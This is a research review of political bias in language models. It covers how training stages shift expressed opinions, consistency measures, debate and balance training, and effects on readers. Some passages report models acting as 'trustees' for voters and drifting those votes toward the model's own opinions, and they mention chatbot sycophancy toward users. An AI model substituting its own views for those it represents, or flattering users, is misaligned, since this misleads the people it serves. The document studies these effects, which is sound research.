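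In *The Political Preferences of LLMs*, Rozado (2024) gave 11 political tests to 24 chat models and five base models. Most of the chat models scored left of centre. The base models scored near the centre, as did a set of random answers. On average, 42% of the base models' replies were unusable, compared with 11% for the chat models. Rozado used another model to match each reply to a permitted answer, and its matches agreed with his own judgment for only 56% of the base-model replies he checked. He therefore considers the base-model results inconclusive. *Navigating the digital spectrum* (2026) similarly warns, in discussing a very small Gemma model, that a score near the centre is not evidence of centrist views if the model answers unreliably.

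*The Political Ideology of Large Language Models* used base models that were better at answering. The researchers gave their 46 American policy questions to the base and instruction-tuned versions of Falcon 3, Llama 3.1 70B and Qwen 2.5 7B. Each version answered every question ten times, five with "Support" listed first and five with "Oppose" first, and the researchers kept its most common answer to each question. The counts in the table follow from the percentages and variances they report.

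| Model | Conservative answers, base | Conservative answers, tuned | Variance, base | Variance, tuned |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Falcon 3 | 17 of 41 | 9 of 42 | 0.97 | 0.67 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 12 of 46 | 8 of 46 | 0.77 | 0.57 |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 21 of 45 | 9 of 46 | 1.00 | 0.63 |

All three tuned models gave fewer conservative answers than their base models. On a left-right scale where the average strong Democrat scores −3.06, Qwen moved 3.4 points to the left, Falcon 2.9 and Llama 1.0. All three ended near −2.75. Llama moved least because its base model already leaned left. With questions from the 2024 edition of the survey, the shifts were 3.0 points for Qwen, 2.4 for Falcon and 1.6 for Llama.

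Three model families are a small sample, but the shift was in the same direction in both surveys and in most of the earlier comparisons, so post-training probably does often move a model's expressed opinions to the left. These comparisons can't show that RLHF is responsible, because post-training also trains the model to imitate example answers.

### Which stage of training is responsible

Bhatia and colleagues separated the two stages by training four base models from the Llama 3 and Qwen 3 families themselves. At regular intervals during training, they checked the models' answers to 550 questions on 11 topics. GPT-4o estimated how likely each answer was to support the topic, oppose it or stay neutral.

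Imitation changed the models quickly, in a direction that depended on the examples. WildChat contains real conversations with ChatGPT, and 72% of its relevant examples were neutral. Training on it raised the smallest Llama's probability of giving a neutral answer about immigration by 0.38, with nearly all of the increase in the first tenth of training. Alpaca contains instructions and answers written by AI, and 67% of its relevant examples were supportive. Training the same Llama on Alpaca raised its probability of supporting immigration by 0.15 and barely raised its probability of giving a neutral answer. The makers of both datasets mainly wanted to teach models to follow instructions, so training can cause these shifts without a political aim.

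The researchers then applied three methods of preference training. PPO is the usual algorithm for RLHF. DPO trains directly on pairs of preferred and rejected answers without a separate reward model, and SimPO is a simpler variant of DPO. The table shows how the probability of a neutral answer changed after training on UltraFeedback, a popular dataset.

| Topic | PPO | DPO | SimPO |
|---|---|---|---|
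| Abortion | −0.05 | −0.13 | −0.10 |
| Immigration | −0.10 | −0.12 | −0.17 |
| Climate change | −0.18 | −0.10 | −0.24 |

Bhatia and colleagues describe the changes from preference training as minimal to none. That seems too strong for the UltraFeedback dataset. Neutrality fell in all nine cases, and a fall of 0.24 is more than half the largest change they report from imitation. Preference training may have made the models somewhat more likely to take a side. However, UltraFeedback's ratings come from AI models, so this is weak evidence about human raters. When the researchers used a dataset with human ratings, the models' stances on abortion stayed about the same.

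Preference training can have a larger effect when the two answers in each pair take clearly different stances. The researchers created 9,453 pairs in which one answer supported a position and the other opposed it. When they rewarded support for immigration, DPO raised the smallest Llama model's probability of supporting it by 0.53. PPO hardly changed that probability, probably because of the penalty for moving away from the starting model. A weaker penalty allowed larger changes.

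In an example from outside politics, *Measuring the Assistant's Harmlessness Preferences on the User Turn* (2026) traced a preference for harmless options through the training of OLMo 3.1 32B Instruct. The preference barely changed during imitation training, then rose sharply during preference training on pairs of chat answers. It didn't appear in a related model whose preference pairs rewarded better reasoning. The preference therefore seems to depend more on what the pairs reward than on whether a model has gone through preference training.

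The political content of the training data also suggests that imitation is important. *What Is The Political Content in LLMs' Pre- and Post-Training Data?* classified samples from each stage of OLMo 3's training. Left-leaning documents outnumbered right-leaning ones by 1.8 to 1 in the main pretraining data, but by 6.3 to 1 in the imitation data and 4.5 to 1 in the preference data. However, only about 2% to 3% of the post-training documents took a political side.

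The stances in the data also matched the model's own stances well on eight policy issues. The correlation was 0.92 between the base model and its main pretraining data, and 0.96 between the model after imitation training and its imitation data. These correlations can't establish which data caused which opinions, because all the datasets leaned the same way on every issue. A model's stances would probably correlate well even with those in a dataset it wasn't trained on.

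*Better Aligned with Survey Respondents or Training Data?* (2025) compared an earlier OLMo model's views on 32 Supreme Court cases with its post-training data and found no significant correlation. However, the study could easily have missed a connection, because only 15 of the cases had any relevant documents in the imitation data and only 10 had any in the preference data.

These studies suggest that imitation training is the more likely source of most of the political shift in open models. Commercial models may differ, because their preference data, which developers rarely publish, could contain clearer political signals. Later training stages can affect other kinds of bias. *Deep and shallow biases in language models* (2026) reports that a general measure of bias in a smaller OLMo 3 model rose from 35.8% after imitation training to 46.2% after preference training and 51.5% after a final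 stage of reinforcement learning.

### Consistency across issues

Aldahoul and colleagues also conclude that tuning makes a model's opinions more coherent. The base models' variances were close to or above the median voter's 0.79, while the tuned models' variances were close to strong partisans' 0.61. They present this result as exploratory.

Response variance depends only on how the answers are split, so the two halves of the table contain the same information. The fall in variance is another measure of the shift to the left.

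A base model may also simply be bad at answering surveys. Suppose base Qwen has the same opinions as tuned Qwen but answers some questions at random. The tuned version gave liberal answers about 80% of the time and the base version about 53%, so almost 90% of the base model's answers would have to be random, and its answers under the two orders would agree only about 55% of the time. Aldahoul and colleagues found agreement above 85% for all three base models, so random answering can't explain the result for Qwen. It can't explain the result for Falcon either, where the predicted agreement is about 65%. For Llama, whose lean changed much less, the predicted agreement is 86%, so random answering could account for the whole difference.

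A model could still give stable answers simply by answering "Support" to everything. Asking about the opposite of each proposal would reveal this. The researchers found a similar problem in a fourth base model, Mistral Nemo, which always chose the first option, and they excluded it.

Other measures of consistency give the opposite result. Moore, Deshpande and Yang (2024), in *Are Large Language Models Consistent over Value-laden Questions?*, asked models several related questions on each topic, such as whether euthanasia is morally acceptable and whether it should be legal. Base models were more consistent than tuned ones, and the largest Llama 3 base model was about 60% more consistent than its tuned version.

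This result may also come from how the researchers measured consistency. They compared the probabilities a model gave to each option, not just its most likely answer. If the probability of "yes" drops from 55% on one question to 45% on the next, the model's preferred answer changes, but the measured difference is almost zero. A drop from 95% to 5% produces a very large difference. A base model with no strong preferences would therefore look consistent on every topic. Moore and colleagues found roughly this pattern. Base models were about equally consistent on all topics, while tuned models and people were less consistent on euthanasia than on women's rights. A base model's uncertainty can therefore look like inconsistency in one study and consistency in another, depending on the measure.

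Santurkar and colleagues identified the demographic groups whose opinions were closest to a model's overall, then checked how often the same groups were closest on each of 23 topics. The resulting consistency scores ranged from 0.56 to 0.62 for base models and from 0.39 to 0.58 for tuned models. OpenAI's later tuned models scored higher than its earlier ones, but the newest, text-davinci-003, scored only slightly higher than the related base model, davinci (0.575 against 0.562). Even text-davinci-003 gave fairly conservative answers about religion.

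Chance differences between training runs add more uncertainty. *Planted in Pretraining, Swayed by Finetuning* (2025) trained OLMo on the same instruction data three times, changing only the random seed, which affects details such as the order of examples. The three models scored 0.04, 0.35 and 0.02 for in-group bias, a tendency to favour one's own group. Someone comparing one base model with one tuned version could mistake a difference like this for an effect of post-training. Chance is less of a concern for the leftward shift, which appeared in all three families.

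The claim that post-training raises constraint is therefore unproven. A better test would measure the connections between issues directly. For example, researchers could train the base and tuned versions of a model to change their position on abortion, then ask both about taxes. If post-training had linked the issues, the tuned version's answers about taxes should shift more than the base version's.

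### Loss of variety

Post-training can also reduce the variety of a model's answers. For most poll questions, text-davinci-003 gave one option a probability above 99%. It almost always approved of Joe Biden, although Democrats were more divided. Santurkar and colleagues found that its answers resembled the most common opinion among liberals and moderates more than the range of opinions within either group.

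A model that gives the same answer almost every time will seem surer of its views, but greater consistency doesn't explain why the variance fell in the comparison by Aldahoul and colleagues. They used each version's most common answer to each question, which stays the same if its probability rises from 60% to 99%. Post-training must therefore have changed the most common answer to some of the questions.

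A model that defaults to one opinion may still argue for others if a user asks. In *POW*, Azzopardi and Moshfeghi (2025) had 27 models write essays on political statements, first without a role and then in roles such as an authoritarian or an economic right-winger. They measured how much of the Political Compass each model's essays covered. Llama 2 covered 1.7%, Llama 3 14.8% and Llama 4 50.6%, although each version's default position was further to the economic left than the last. The study didn't include base models for comparison, so it can't show how much variety post-training removed. But it does show that a model can have both a stronger default lean than its predecessor and a wider range of positions it will argue for.

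### Considerations within one issue

These comparisons measure survey answers, overall stances or scores for single statements. None tests whether post-training makes a model treat every consideration as favoring its conclusion, so the effect of human feedback on belief overkill remains an open question. The closest result is the fall in neutral answers that Bhatia and colleagues observed, but a model can take a side and still acknowledge that side's drawbacks.

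*Planted in Pretraining, Swayed by Finetuning* tested for confirmation bias, the tendency to favour evidence for what one already believes. After training on either of two instruction datasets, OLMo's average score was 0.04, no larger than the typical variation between random seeds. This gives little reason to suspect a strong effect in that model, but the training was by imitation, so the result can't show what human feedback does.

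OLMo 3 would be a good model for a direct test, because its developers have released a version from each stage of training. Researchers could check whether changing a policy's inequality forecast alters each version's rating of a warning about public debt. They would need to present the task to the base model as a document to complete, such as a partly filled table of expert ratings, and use the same format for the later versions. If the forecast already affected the rating in the base model, that effect would have come from its training text. If the effect appeared only after preference training, the preference data would be the likely cause.

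A second experiment could test the effect of raters' tastes. Researchers could take a model already trained by imitation and train one copy on pairs where the preferred answer leaves out a policy's drawbacks, and another on pairs where the preferred answer includes them. Both copies would see equal numbers of liberal and conservative answers, written with equal confidence. They would then each be asked to rate the costs and benefits of new policies one at a time. If the first copy only wrote more one-sided essays, it would have learned a style of argument. If it also rated the drawbacks of policies it supported as less likely or less serious, the training would have produced belief overkill.

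## Trials of ways to get costs and benefits weighed

Someone who asks a chatbot about a policy can change the question or break it into parts. Developers can also retrain the model and change what they reward. Researchers have tried all three methods, though seldom on belief overkill itself.

### Asking for the other side

Considering the opposite is one of the best-known remedies for bias in people. Lord, Lepper and Preston (1984), in *Considering the opposite*, tested it in two experiments, one on how people take in new evidence about social issues and one on how they test their impressions of someone's personality. According to Mind Hacks' *How to overcome bias* (2017), the participants included people with strong views for or against the death penalty. The experimenters asked some people to be as fair and unbiased as possible, and others to consider whether they would have judged a study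 the same way if it had reached the opposite result. Considering the opposite reduced bias more than the appeal to fairness did in both experiments. Most people probably think they are already being fair, so telling them to be fair gives them nothing new to do.

The same instruction might work on a language model for a different reason. It makes the model write opposing considerations into its context, and one-sided text there can pull later answers towards the side it favours. This pull would help if the model's first answer was lopsided, but it could spoil a sound one. A good test should therefore include questions that the model gets right at first.

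The most detailed test of such prompts on models uses number puzzles. *Failing to Falsify* (Jhaveri, GX-Chen and colleagues, 2026) adapts an experiment that the psychologist Peter Wason ran on people in 1960. A model sees three numbers that obey a hidden rule, such as 79, 43, 31. It guesses the rule, proposes three more numbers, learns whether they obey the rule, and guesses again, for up to 45 rounds. Suppose the rule is that no number may be larger than the one before it, but the model guesses that all three must be prime. If it tests 7, 5, 3, it learns that they obey the rule and keeps its wrong guess. It would discover the mistake by testing 8, 6, 4, which obey the rule but aren't prime. With the ordinary prompt, every model ran more tests that fitted its guess than tests that contradicted it.

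Jhaveri and colleagues then tried two prompts from research on people. "Think in opposites" is an instruction to pick one property of the last three numbers the model tried and try numbers with the opposite property. "Dual goal" is an instruction to find two rules at once, the hidden rule and its complement, so numbers that break one rule are examples of the other. They report that the prompts raised the average success rate from 42% to 56%. Those figures match the results for the six models that write out their reasoning before answering. The other five did much worse, as these averages of the paper's results show.

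| Prompt | Models that reason first (% solved) | Other models (% solved) |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 42 | 19 |
| Think in opposites | 55 | 25 |
| Dual goal | 57 | 13 |

Three Qwen models solved more puzzles when they reasoned first, but a smaller share of their tests challenged their guesses. The researchers also trained models on the behaviour that the prompts produced. These models did better on another kind of discovery puzzle and corrected more of their own mistakes in mathematics.

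All these tasks have checkable answers. In the number puzzle, the model gets feedback after every test on whether the numbers obey the rule. A model that looks for drawbacks in a congestion charge gets no such feedback, so it could invent a weak objection, dismiss it, and appear to have considered the opposite. The prompt that gives *Could you be wrong* (2025) its title would be even easier to satisfy, because a model can say it might be wrong about the charge without naming any costs.

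*Single LLM Debate, MoLaCE* (2025) reports that the accuracy of models' answers varies strongly with the slant of the question. Its example is a question about whether science has proved that small doses of the flavouring MSG are harmful. A user who wants a fair answer should remove the slant from the question before trying more elaborate methods.

A more direct approach is to ask for the best case on each side. Models can usually do this well, and in the study by Carro and colleagues they argued clearly even against their own views. But asking for two cases sets the form of the answer before the model has considered the evidence. If someone asks for the best case for and against fluoride in drinking water, the reply will probably contain two paragraphs of similar length. The prompt would then have caused false balance, because experts largely agree that fluoridation is effective.

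Asking the model how strong each case is would reduce this problem but bring back the original one. Radharapu and colleagues found that models tend to pick a side even on questions they label debatable.

### Asking about long-term interests

Another approach is to ask a model to think further ahead. Political theorists distinguish between a delegate, who votes as constituents would, and a trustee, who votes for whatever seems best for those constituents. In *From Delegates to Trustees*, Fulay, Zhu and colleagues (2025) had four models play both roles for 100 American voters invented by GPT-4o. The models voted on contested policies, such as raising the minimum wage, and on five others where experts largely agree, such as vaccination.

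As a delegate, a model simply predicted how the voter would vote. As a trustee, it estimated from 0 to 100 how well off the voter would be after a yes vote and after a no vote. In one version it did this for six successive five-year periods, and a formula added up the scores:

total = u₀ + αu₁ + α²u₂ + α³u₃ + α⁴u₄ + α⁵u₅,

where u₀ is the score for the first five years and α, between 0 and 1, sets how much the future counts. The trustee voted for whichever option had the larger total. A simpler version used one short-term and one long-term score for each option.

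The researchers also asked each model for its own position, without describing a voter. The table shows how often the votes on contested policies matched that position.

| Model | As delegate (%) | As trustee, weighted towards the long term (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet | 57 | 72 |
| Claude Haiku | 65 | 78 |
| GPT-4o | 63 | 83 |
| GPT-4o mini | 62 | 73 |

Thinking about the long term moved every model's votes towards its own opinion. Average support for more immigration across the four models rose from 59% to 92%. Most of the change came in votes cast on behalf of Republican and low-income voters. When the models voted as delegates on behalf of Republicans, 19% of the votes matched the model's opinion, compared with nearly 62% when they voted as trustees. The figure for Democrats fell slightly, from 92% to 86%.

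On the policies where experts agree, most votes moved towards the experts' position. Support for restricting carbon emissions rose from 75% to nearly 100%. Fulay and colleagues see this as a benefit of the trustee role, to be weighed against its bias on contested policies. But the models' own positions already matched the experts' on all five policies, so a drift towards the models' own positions would explain both the shift towards experts and the bias. A trustee's agreement with experts on vaccines is therefore little reason to trust its votes on immigration.

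Some of the shift could be justified, since a poor voter might oppose universal healthcare and still benefit from it for 30 years. But the voters are fictional, so nobody can check whether a score of 80 for the years 2045 to 2050 is right. A model's general opinion of a policy can easily influence forecasts that far ahead. The formula doesn't correct for this, because it adds up the model's scores, and the same opinion can affect all of them.

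### Scoring each consideration separately

Daniel Kahneman, Dan Lovallo and Olivier Sibony proposed a way to handle this problem in business decisions. Before a board discusses whether to buy another company, for example, it agrees on a few important questions, such as whether the price is fair and whether the managers would stay. People then answer each question independently, from the evidence that bears on it. Kahneman and his co-authors call these answers mediating assessments. People wait until all the answers are in before they use intuition or reach a verdict on the purchase.

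People find it hard to forget the last question when they answer the next one, but a language model can start each one in a fresh context. For a policy, the procedure could go like this:

1. Choose the considerations, and how much weight each deserves, before scoring anything.
2. Open a new context for each consideration, supply only the relevant facts, and ask for an estimate followed by a score.
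3. Multiply each score by its weight and add up the results.
4. Show the model all the scores and ask for a recommendation.

Suppose a city is considering a congestion charge that would start at either 5 a.m. or 7 a.m. Most cleaners have driven to work by 7 a.m. The invented scores below run from −5 to 5, where 0 means no better or worse than having no charge. The weights add up to 10.

| Consideration | Weight | Score, 5 a.m. start | Weight × score | Score, 7 a.m. start | Weight × score |
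|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Journey times | 3 | 4 | 12 | 4 | 12 |
| Air quality | 2 | 2 | 4 | 2 | 4 |
| Road safety | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Money raised | 1 | 3 | 3 | 2 | 2 |
| Low-paid drivers | 3 | −4 | −12 | −1 | −3 |
| Total | 10 | | 8 | | 16 |

The burden on low-paid drivers cuts the total for the 5 a.m. charge from 20 to 8. The charge is still better than nothing, but the later start is twice as good.

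Now suppose the model scores everything in one context, after writing several paragraphs in favour of the charge. It might add that few low-paid people drive, that the rest could take the bus, and that critics exaggerate the cost. It then gives low-paid drivers a score of −1 for both versions. The 5 a.m. charge now totals 17 and the 7 a.m. charge still totals 16. The model was right to support a charge, but it recommends the worse version because its scores no longer reflect the problem that the later start would solve. Belief overkill can therefore do harm even when the general conclusion is correct.

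A model that opposed the charge would change other scores. If it lowered the 5 a.m. journey time score from 4 to 1 and the air quality score from 2 to 0, the total would fall from 8 to −5, and the city would reject a useful policy.

Coherence pressure can also affect the weights. A model might keep the −4 for low-paid drivers but lower their weight from 3 to 1, which would raise the total for the 5 a.m. charge from 8 to 16. The weights should therefore come before the scores. They express values, so the user or the city council should probably choose them.

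Asking for the same score in both ways, with the same facts, would also show how far the model's earlier text had moved it.

Fresh contexts can't remove associations the model learned in training. The words "congestion charge" may be enough to trigger a general attitude for or against. One precaution is to leave out the policy and ask how an extra £1,200 a year in travel costs would affect a cleaner.

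Separate scoring has its own drawbacks. Journey times and air quality both depend on how many drivers stay away, so one bad estimate of that number would distort both scores. The model may also miss connections between considerations, such as using the money raised to run earlier buses for cleaners. It can notice these in the last step of the procedure, but coherence pressure can also return there, so the separate scores should stay visible next to the recommendation.

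Researchers have tested parts of this procedure on models. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* kept criteria separate, but only for grading written work. Fulay and colleagues used a formula to combine a model's scores, but each score covered everything that would happen to a voter in a given period. Neither study scored each of a policy's costs and benefits in a fresh context and then compared those scores with scores from a shared context, although doing so would take few resources.

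### Debate

In a debate, one model argues for a claim, another argues against it, and a person or a third model decides. Each debater has a reason to bring up what the other leaves out, so the judge doesn't depend on one side's account.

*AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims* (2025) tested whether people judge factual claims about COVID-19 and climate change more accurately when they consult two AI advisers who argue opposite sides instead of a single adviser. The human judges held either mainstream or sceptical beliefs about these subjects. Those with two advisers were more accurate, by about 10 percentage points on COVID-19 and about 4 on climate, and their confidence was a better guide to whether they were right.

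Judges with mainstream beliefs gained the most from debate, up to 15.2 points on COVID-19 claims. Sceptical judges, whose beliefs more often led them to the wrong answer at first, gained 4.7 points.

The comparison changes two things at once, because judges with two advisers heard both sides and also heard each side answer the other. Elasky and Nakasako found that on coding and reasoning tasks, only access to a strong model's answers helped the judge. The arguments added nothing measurable and sometimes did harm. In one coding test, the judge accepted wrong solutions 30% of the time with no discussion, 39% after separate consultations and 90% after a debate. Most of the harm came from rounds in which both debaters were wrong.

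These tasks are very different from claims about climate change, so both results may be right. To find out whether debate itself helps with political claims, researchers could give some judges one short statement from each side and no rebuttals. If those judges did as well as the ones who followed a debate, hearing both sides would be enough.

Another difficulty with policy debates is that both sides can be right. A congestion charge can speed up buses and also hurt low-paid commuters such as cleaners, and a judge who has to name a winner must set one of these facts aside. It would be better to hold a separate debate on each consideration, such as whether most low-paid commuters would end up worse off, and use the result as the score for that row of the table. The debaters shouldn't supply the scores, because Prasad and Nguyen found that models grow more confident of winning as they argue.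 One judge may not be enough, because in the debates that Carro and colleagues ran, the judge usually chose the same side of a question whichever model defended it.

### Training for balance

Developers can also train a model to give balanced answers even when users don't ask for them. One goal is Overton pluralism, named after the Overton window, the range of views a society treats as reasonable at a given time. An answer meets this standard if it covers the whole range. According to Stray and colleagues, Poole-Dayan and colleagues (2026) score an answer by the proportion of these views it includes. *From Distributional to Overton Pluralism* reports that post-training already moves models some way towards this goal, because one long answer from a tuned model often combines information that a base model would spread over several answers.

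Adding another view to an answer never lowers its coverage score, even if the answer becomes too long to read. Stray and colleagues prefer to measure approval, because readers can mark down an answer that is tedious or that gives space to a view they reject. Their results suggest that balance lowers ratings only slightly. When participants rated fairness instead of approval, balanced answers scored at most about 2% lower than answers that took the participant's own side. Participants gave very low ratings to 4% of balanced answers, compared with 7% of models' usual answers and 14% of one-sided ones.

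In *From Constitutions to Control*, Gaebler, Isley and colleagues (2026) developed a way to reward specific features of an answer. They turned Anthropic's constitution for Claude into 329 criteria, such as whether an answer overstates its certainty, and used 89 of them in their experiments. A model graded each answer on each criterion, and the reward was a weighted sum of the grades. The researchers changed some of the weights, picked the answer with the highest reward for each question, and trained three open models to imitate those answers.

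The researchers treated arguing for liberal positions and arguing for conservative ones as separate criteria. When they raised the weight on conservative arguments and lowered the weight on liberal ones by the same amount, all three models' answers moved to the right, even on political topics left out of training. In another experiment they penalised sycophancy, which they detected by removing the user's opinion from the prompt and checking whether the answer changed. The trained models responded much less to users' opinions.

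Changing a model's lean is easier than making it balanced. Suppose a grader scores, from 0 to 10, the liberal and conservative arguments in an answer.

| Answer | Liberal arguments | Conservative arguments | Sum | Smaller score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Makes both cases | 5 | 5 | 10 | 5 |
| Makes only the liberal case | 10 | 0 | 10 | 0 |
| Makes neither case | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

A reward based on the difference between the two scores would rate the first and last answers equally. Rewarding the sum wouldn't distinguish the first answer from the second. Rewarding the smaller score would favor the answer that makes both cases, but it would also teach a model to write a respectable case against vaccines.

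Anthropic has used a different kind of reward. *Measuring political bias in Claude* describes training Claude to match written character traits, one of which is to answer so that nobody could identify it as liberal or conservative. A model could satisfy this trait by never weighing costs and benefits, and a careful comparison that ended up supporting one party's policy might count as a failure.

### False balance and declining to conclude

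Anthropic and OpenAI have both written guidance meant to avoid these problems. In its constitution of January 2026, Anthropic asks Claude to give balanced information on contested political questions and, by default, not to volunteer its own opinions. This reticence applies mainly to questions on which informed people disagree because their values differ or the evidence is ambiguous. Where the evidence is clear, Claude should say so plainly and avoid false balance. In the 2025 versions of its Model Spec, which sets out how its models should behave, OpenAI asked for a fair description of the significant views, with more attention to those with more support.

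Most policy questions involve both facts and values, which it makes sense to treat differently. People can reasonably disagree about whether a city should adopt a congestion charge, but how much faster the buses would run is a question of fact, even if the estimates are uncertain. A model that classifies the whole subject as contested may also become vague about the effect on bus speeds.

In the study by Stray and colleagues, complaints of false balance were more common for balanced answers than for the models' usual ones, but a complaint doesn't prove that an answer was wrong. The five expert-backed policies that Fulay and colleagues used would make a better test. A model trained for balance should still say that childhood vaccines are safe, and when it describes their rare side effects, it should make clear how rare they are.

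A model can weigh a policy's effects without deciding which values matter most. In the congestion example, the 5 a.m. charge scores 20 before counting low-paid drivers, whose score is −4. If w is the weight on low-paid drivers, and the other weights stay the same, the total is

20 − 4w,

which is positive as long as w is less than 5. The model could therefore tell the user that the charge is worth having unless the burden on low-paid drivers matters more than about one and two-thirds times as much as journey times, which have a weight of 3. It could add that a 7 a.m. start would make the choice easier. This leaves the final decision to the user but commits the model to an estimate of every effect, which someone could check. A reply that lists the same five considerations and says that the answer depends on one's priorities commits it to nothing.

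Neither reply reaches a conclusion, so a grader that only checks whether the model took a side would give them the same score. Companies could distinguish the replies in their balance evaluations by changing one of the facts and checking whether the reply changes too.

### Effects on readers

Even a well-weighed answer may not change what people think. Aldahoul and colleagues tested how conversations with chatbots affect people's support for policy proposals. Each participant considered one proposal each on guns, immigration, police and taxes. For each topic, the researchers randomly assigned the participant to one of six conditions. In four of them, the participant talked for three minutes to a model that leaned liberal or conservative on that topic in the researchers' survey. Half of these models had instructions to argue for that side, and the other half simply discussed the proposal.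 In the fifth condition, Claude Sonnet 4.5 had instructions to present both sides, and the sixth had no conversation. Participants then said whether they supported the proposal.

| Comparison | Estimated effect |
|---|---|
| All models with a lean, towards that lean | 3.5 percentage points |
| Models without instructions to argue | −0.2 points |
| Extra effect of instructions to argue | 10.6 points |

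Instructions to argue worked in both directions, but more strongly in the conservative one. *The Political Ideology of Large Language Models* reports that, without these instructions, the data rule out any effect large enough to meet the threshold its researchers had set in advance for a meaningful one.

One-sided answers may be harmful even when nobody asks for them. Natural conversations ended on the side the model had favoured in the survey only 50% of the time, compared with 60% for models instructed to argue. Many of the natural conversations may not have been one-sided at all. If so, the experiment shows that a model's survey lean often doesn't reach its users, but gives little evidence about what happens when it does.

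Presenting both sides didn't detectably shift opinion either. Compared with no conversation, the odds of choosing the conservative side were 1.03 times as high, with a 90% confidence interval from 0.84 to 1.27. This is reassuring for anyone worried that a balanced chatbot might push voters in one direction, but the average would also stay the same if ten people in a hundred became supporters and ten others became opponents. The researchers recorded only support or opposition, so a participant who still supported a gun law but had learned about its drawbacks would be recorded the same way as a supporter who had learned nothing.

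*DeliberationBench* (Hewitt, Kroner Dale and de Font-Reaulx, 2026) used a standard closer to good judgment, based on deliberative polls. In these polls, a random sample of citizens answers questions about some policies, reads balanced briefing material, discusses it in small groups, questions experts who disagree, and then answers again. The researchers took 65 proposals from four such polls and had 4,088 Americans discuss them with one of six models, except for a control group of a quarter of the participants, who talked to the model about travel.

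Conversations about the proposals lasted ten minutes on average, and about 44% of participants said they had changed their views. Across the proposals, the average changes tended to go in the same direction as those in the deliberative polls, both for political proposals (p = 0.02) and for proposals about how chatbots should behave (p = 0.01), which made up half of the topics. The control group showed no such pattern, but a significant result in only one group is weaker evidence than a direct comparison between the two.

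Unlike the polls, the conversations didn't bring people closer together. On a scale from 0 to 10, the gap between the average Democrat and the average Republican shrank by 0.31 in the polls but grew by 0.03 after the conversations, an increase that could easily be chance. Opinions also became slightly more spread out overall, but the difference from the control group was not quite significant (p = 0.07). Hewitt and colleagues suggest that sycophancy may be responsible, since political opponents are less sycophantic than chatbots. Another possibility is that meeting opponents in person makes people more moderate. A chatbot can't provide such meetings, however well it weighs the arguments.

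Chatbots that behaved naturally changed opinions in Hewitt and colleagues' experiment but had no detectable effect in Aldahoul and colleagues'. These results may be compatible, because Hewitt and colleagues counted movement in any direction, while Aldahoul and colleagues looked only for movement towards the model's own lean. People could have learned something from a conversation about taxes without ending up closer to the model's position. The topics also differed, and most Americans have probably thought more about gun control than about ranked-choice voting or how a chatbot should cite its sources.

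Neither experiment measured belief overkill in its participants. Researchers could measure it by asking participants to rate a policy and each of its effects before and after a conversation. One group would read a one-sided answer, another a list of points from both sides, and a third an answer that weighed those points. If weighing helps, supporters of a congestion charge in the third group should become more willing to say that it would hurt low-paid drivers, whether or not they still support it.
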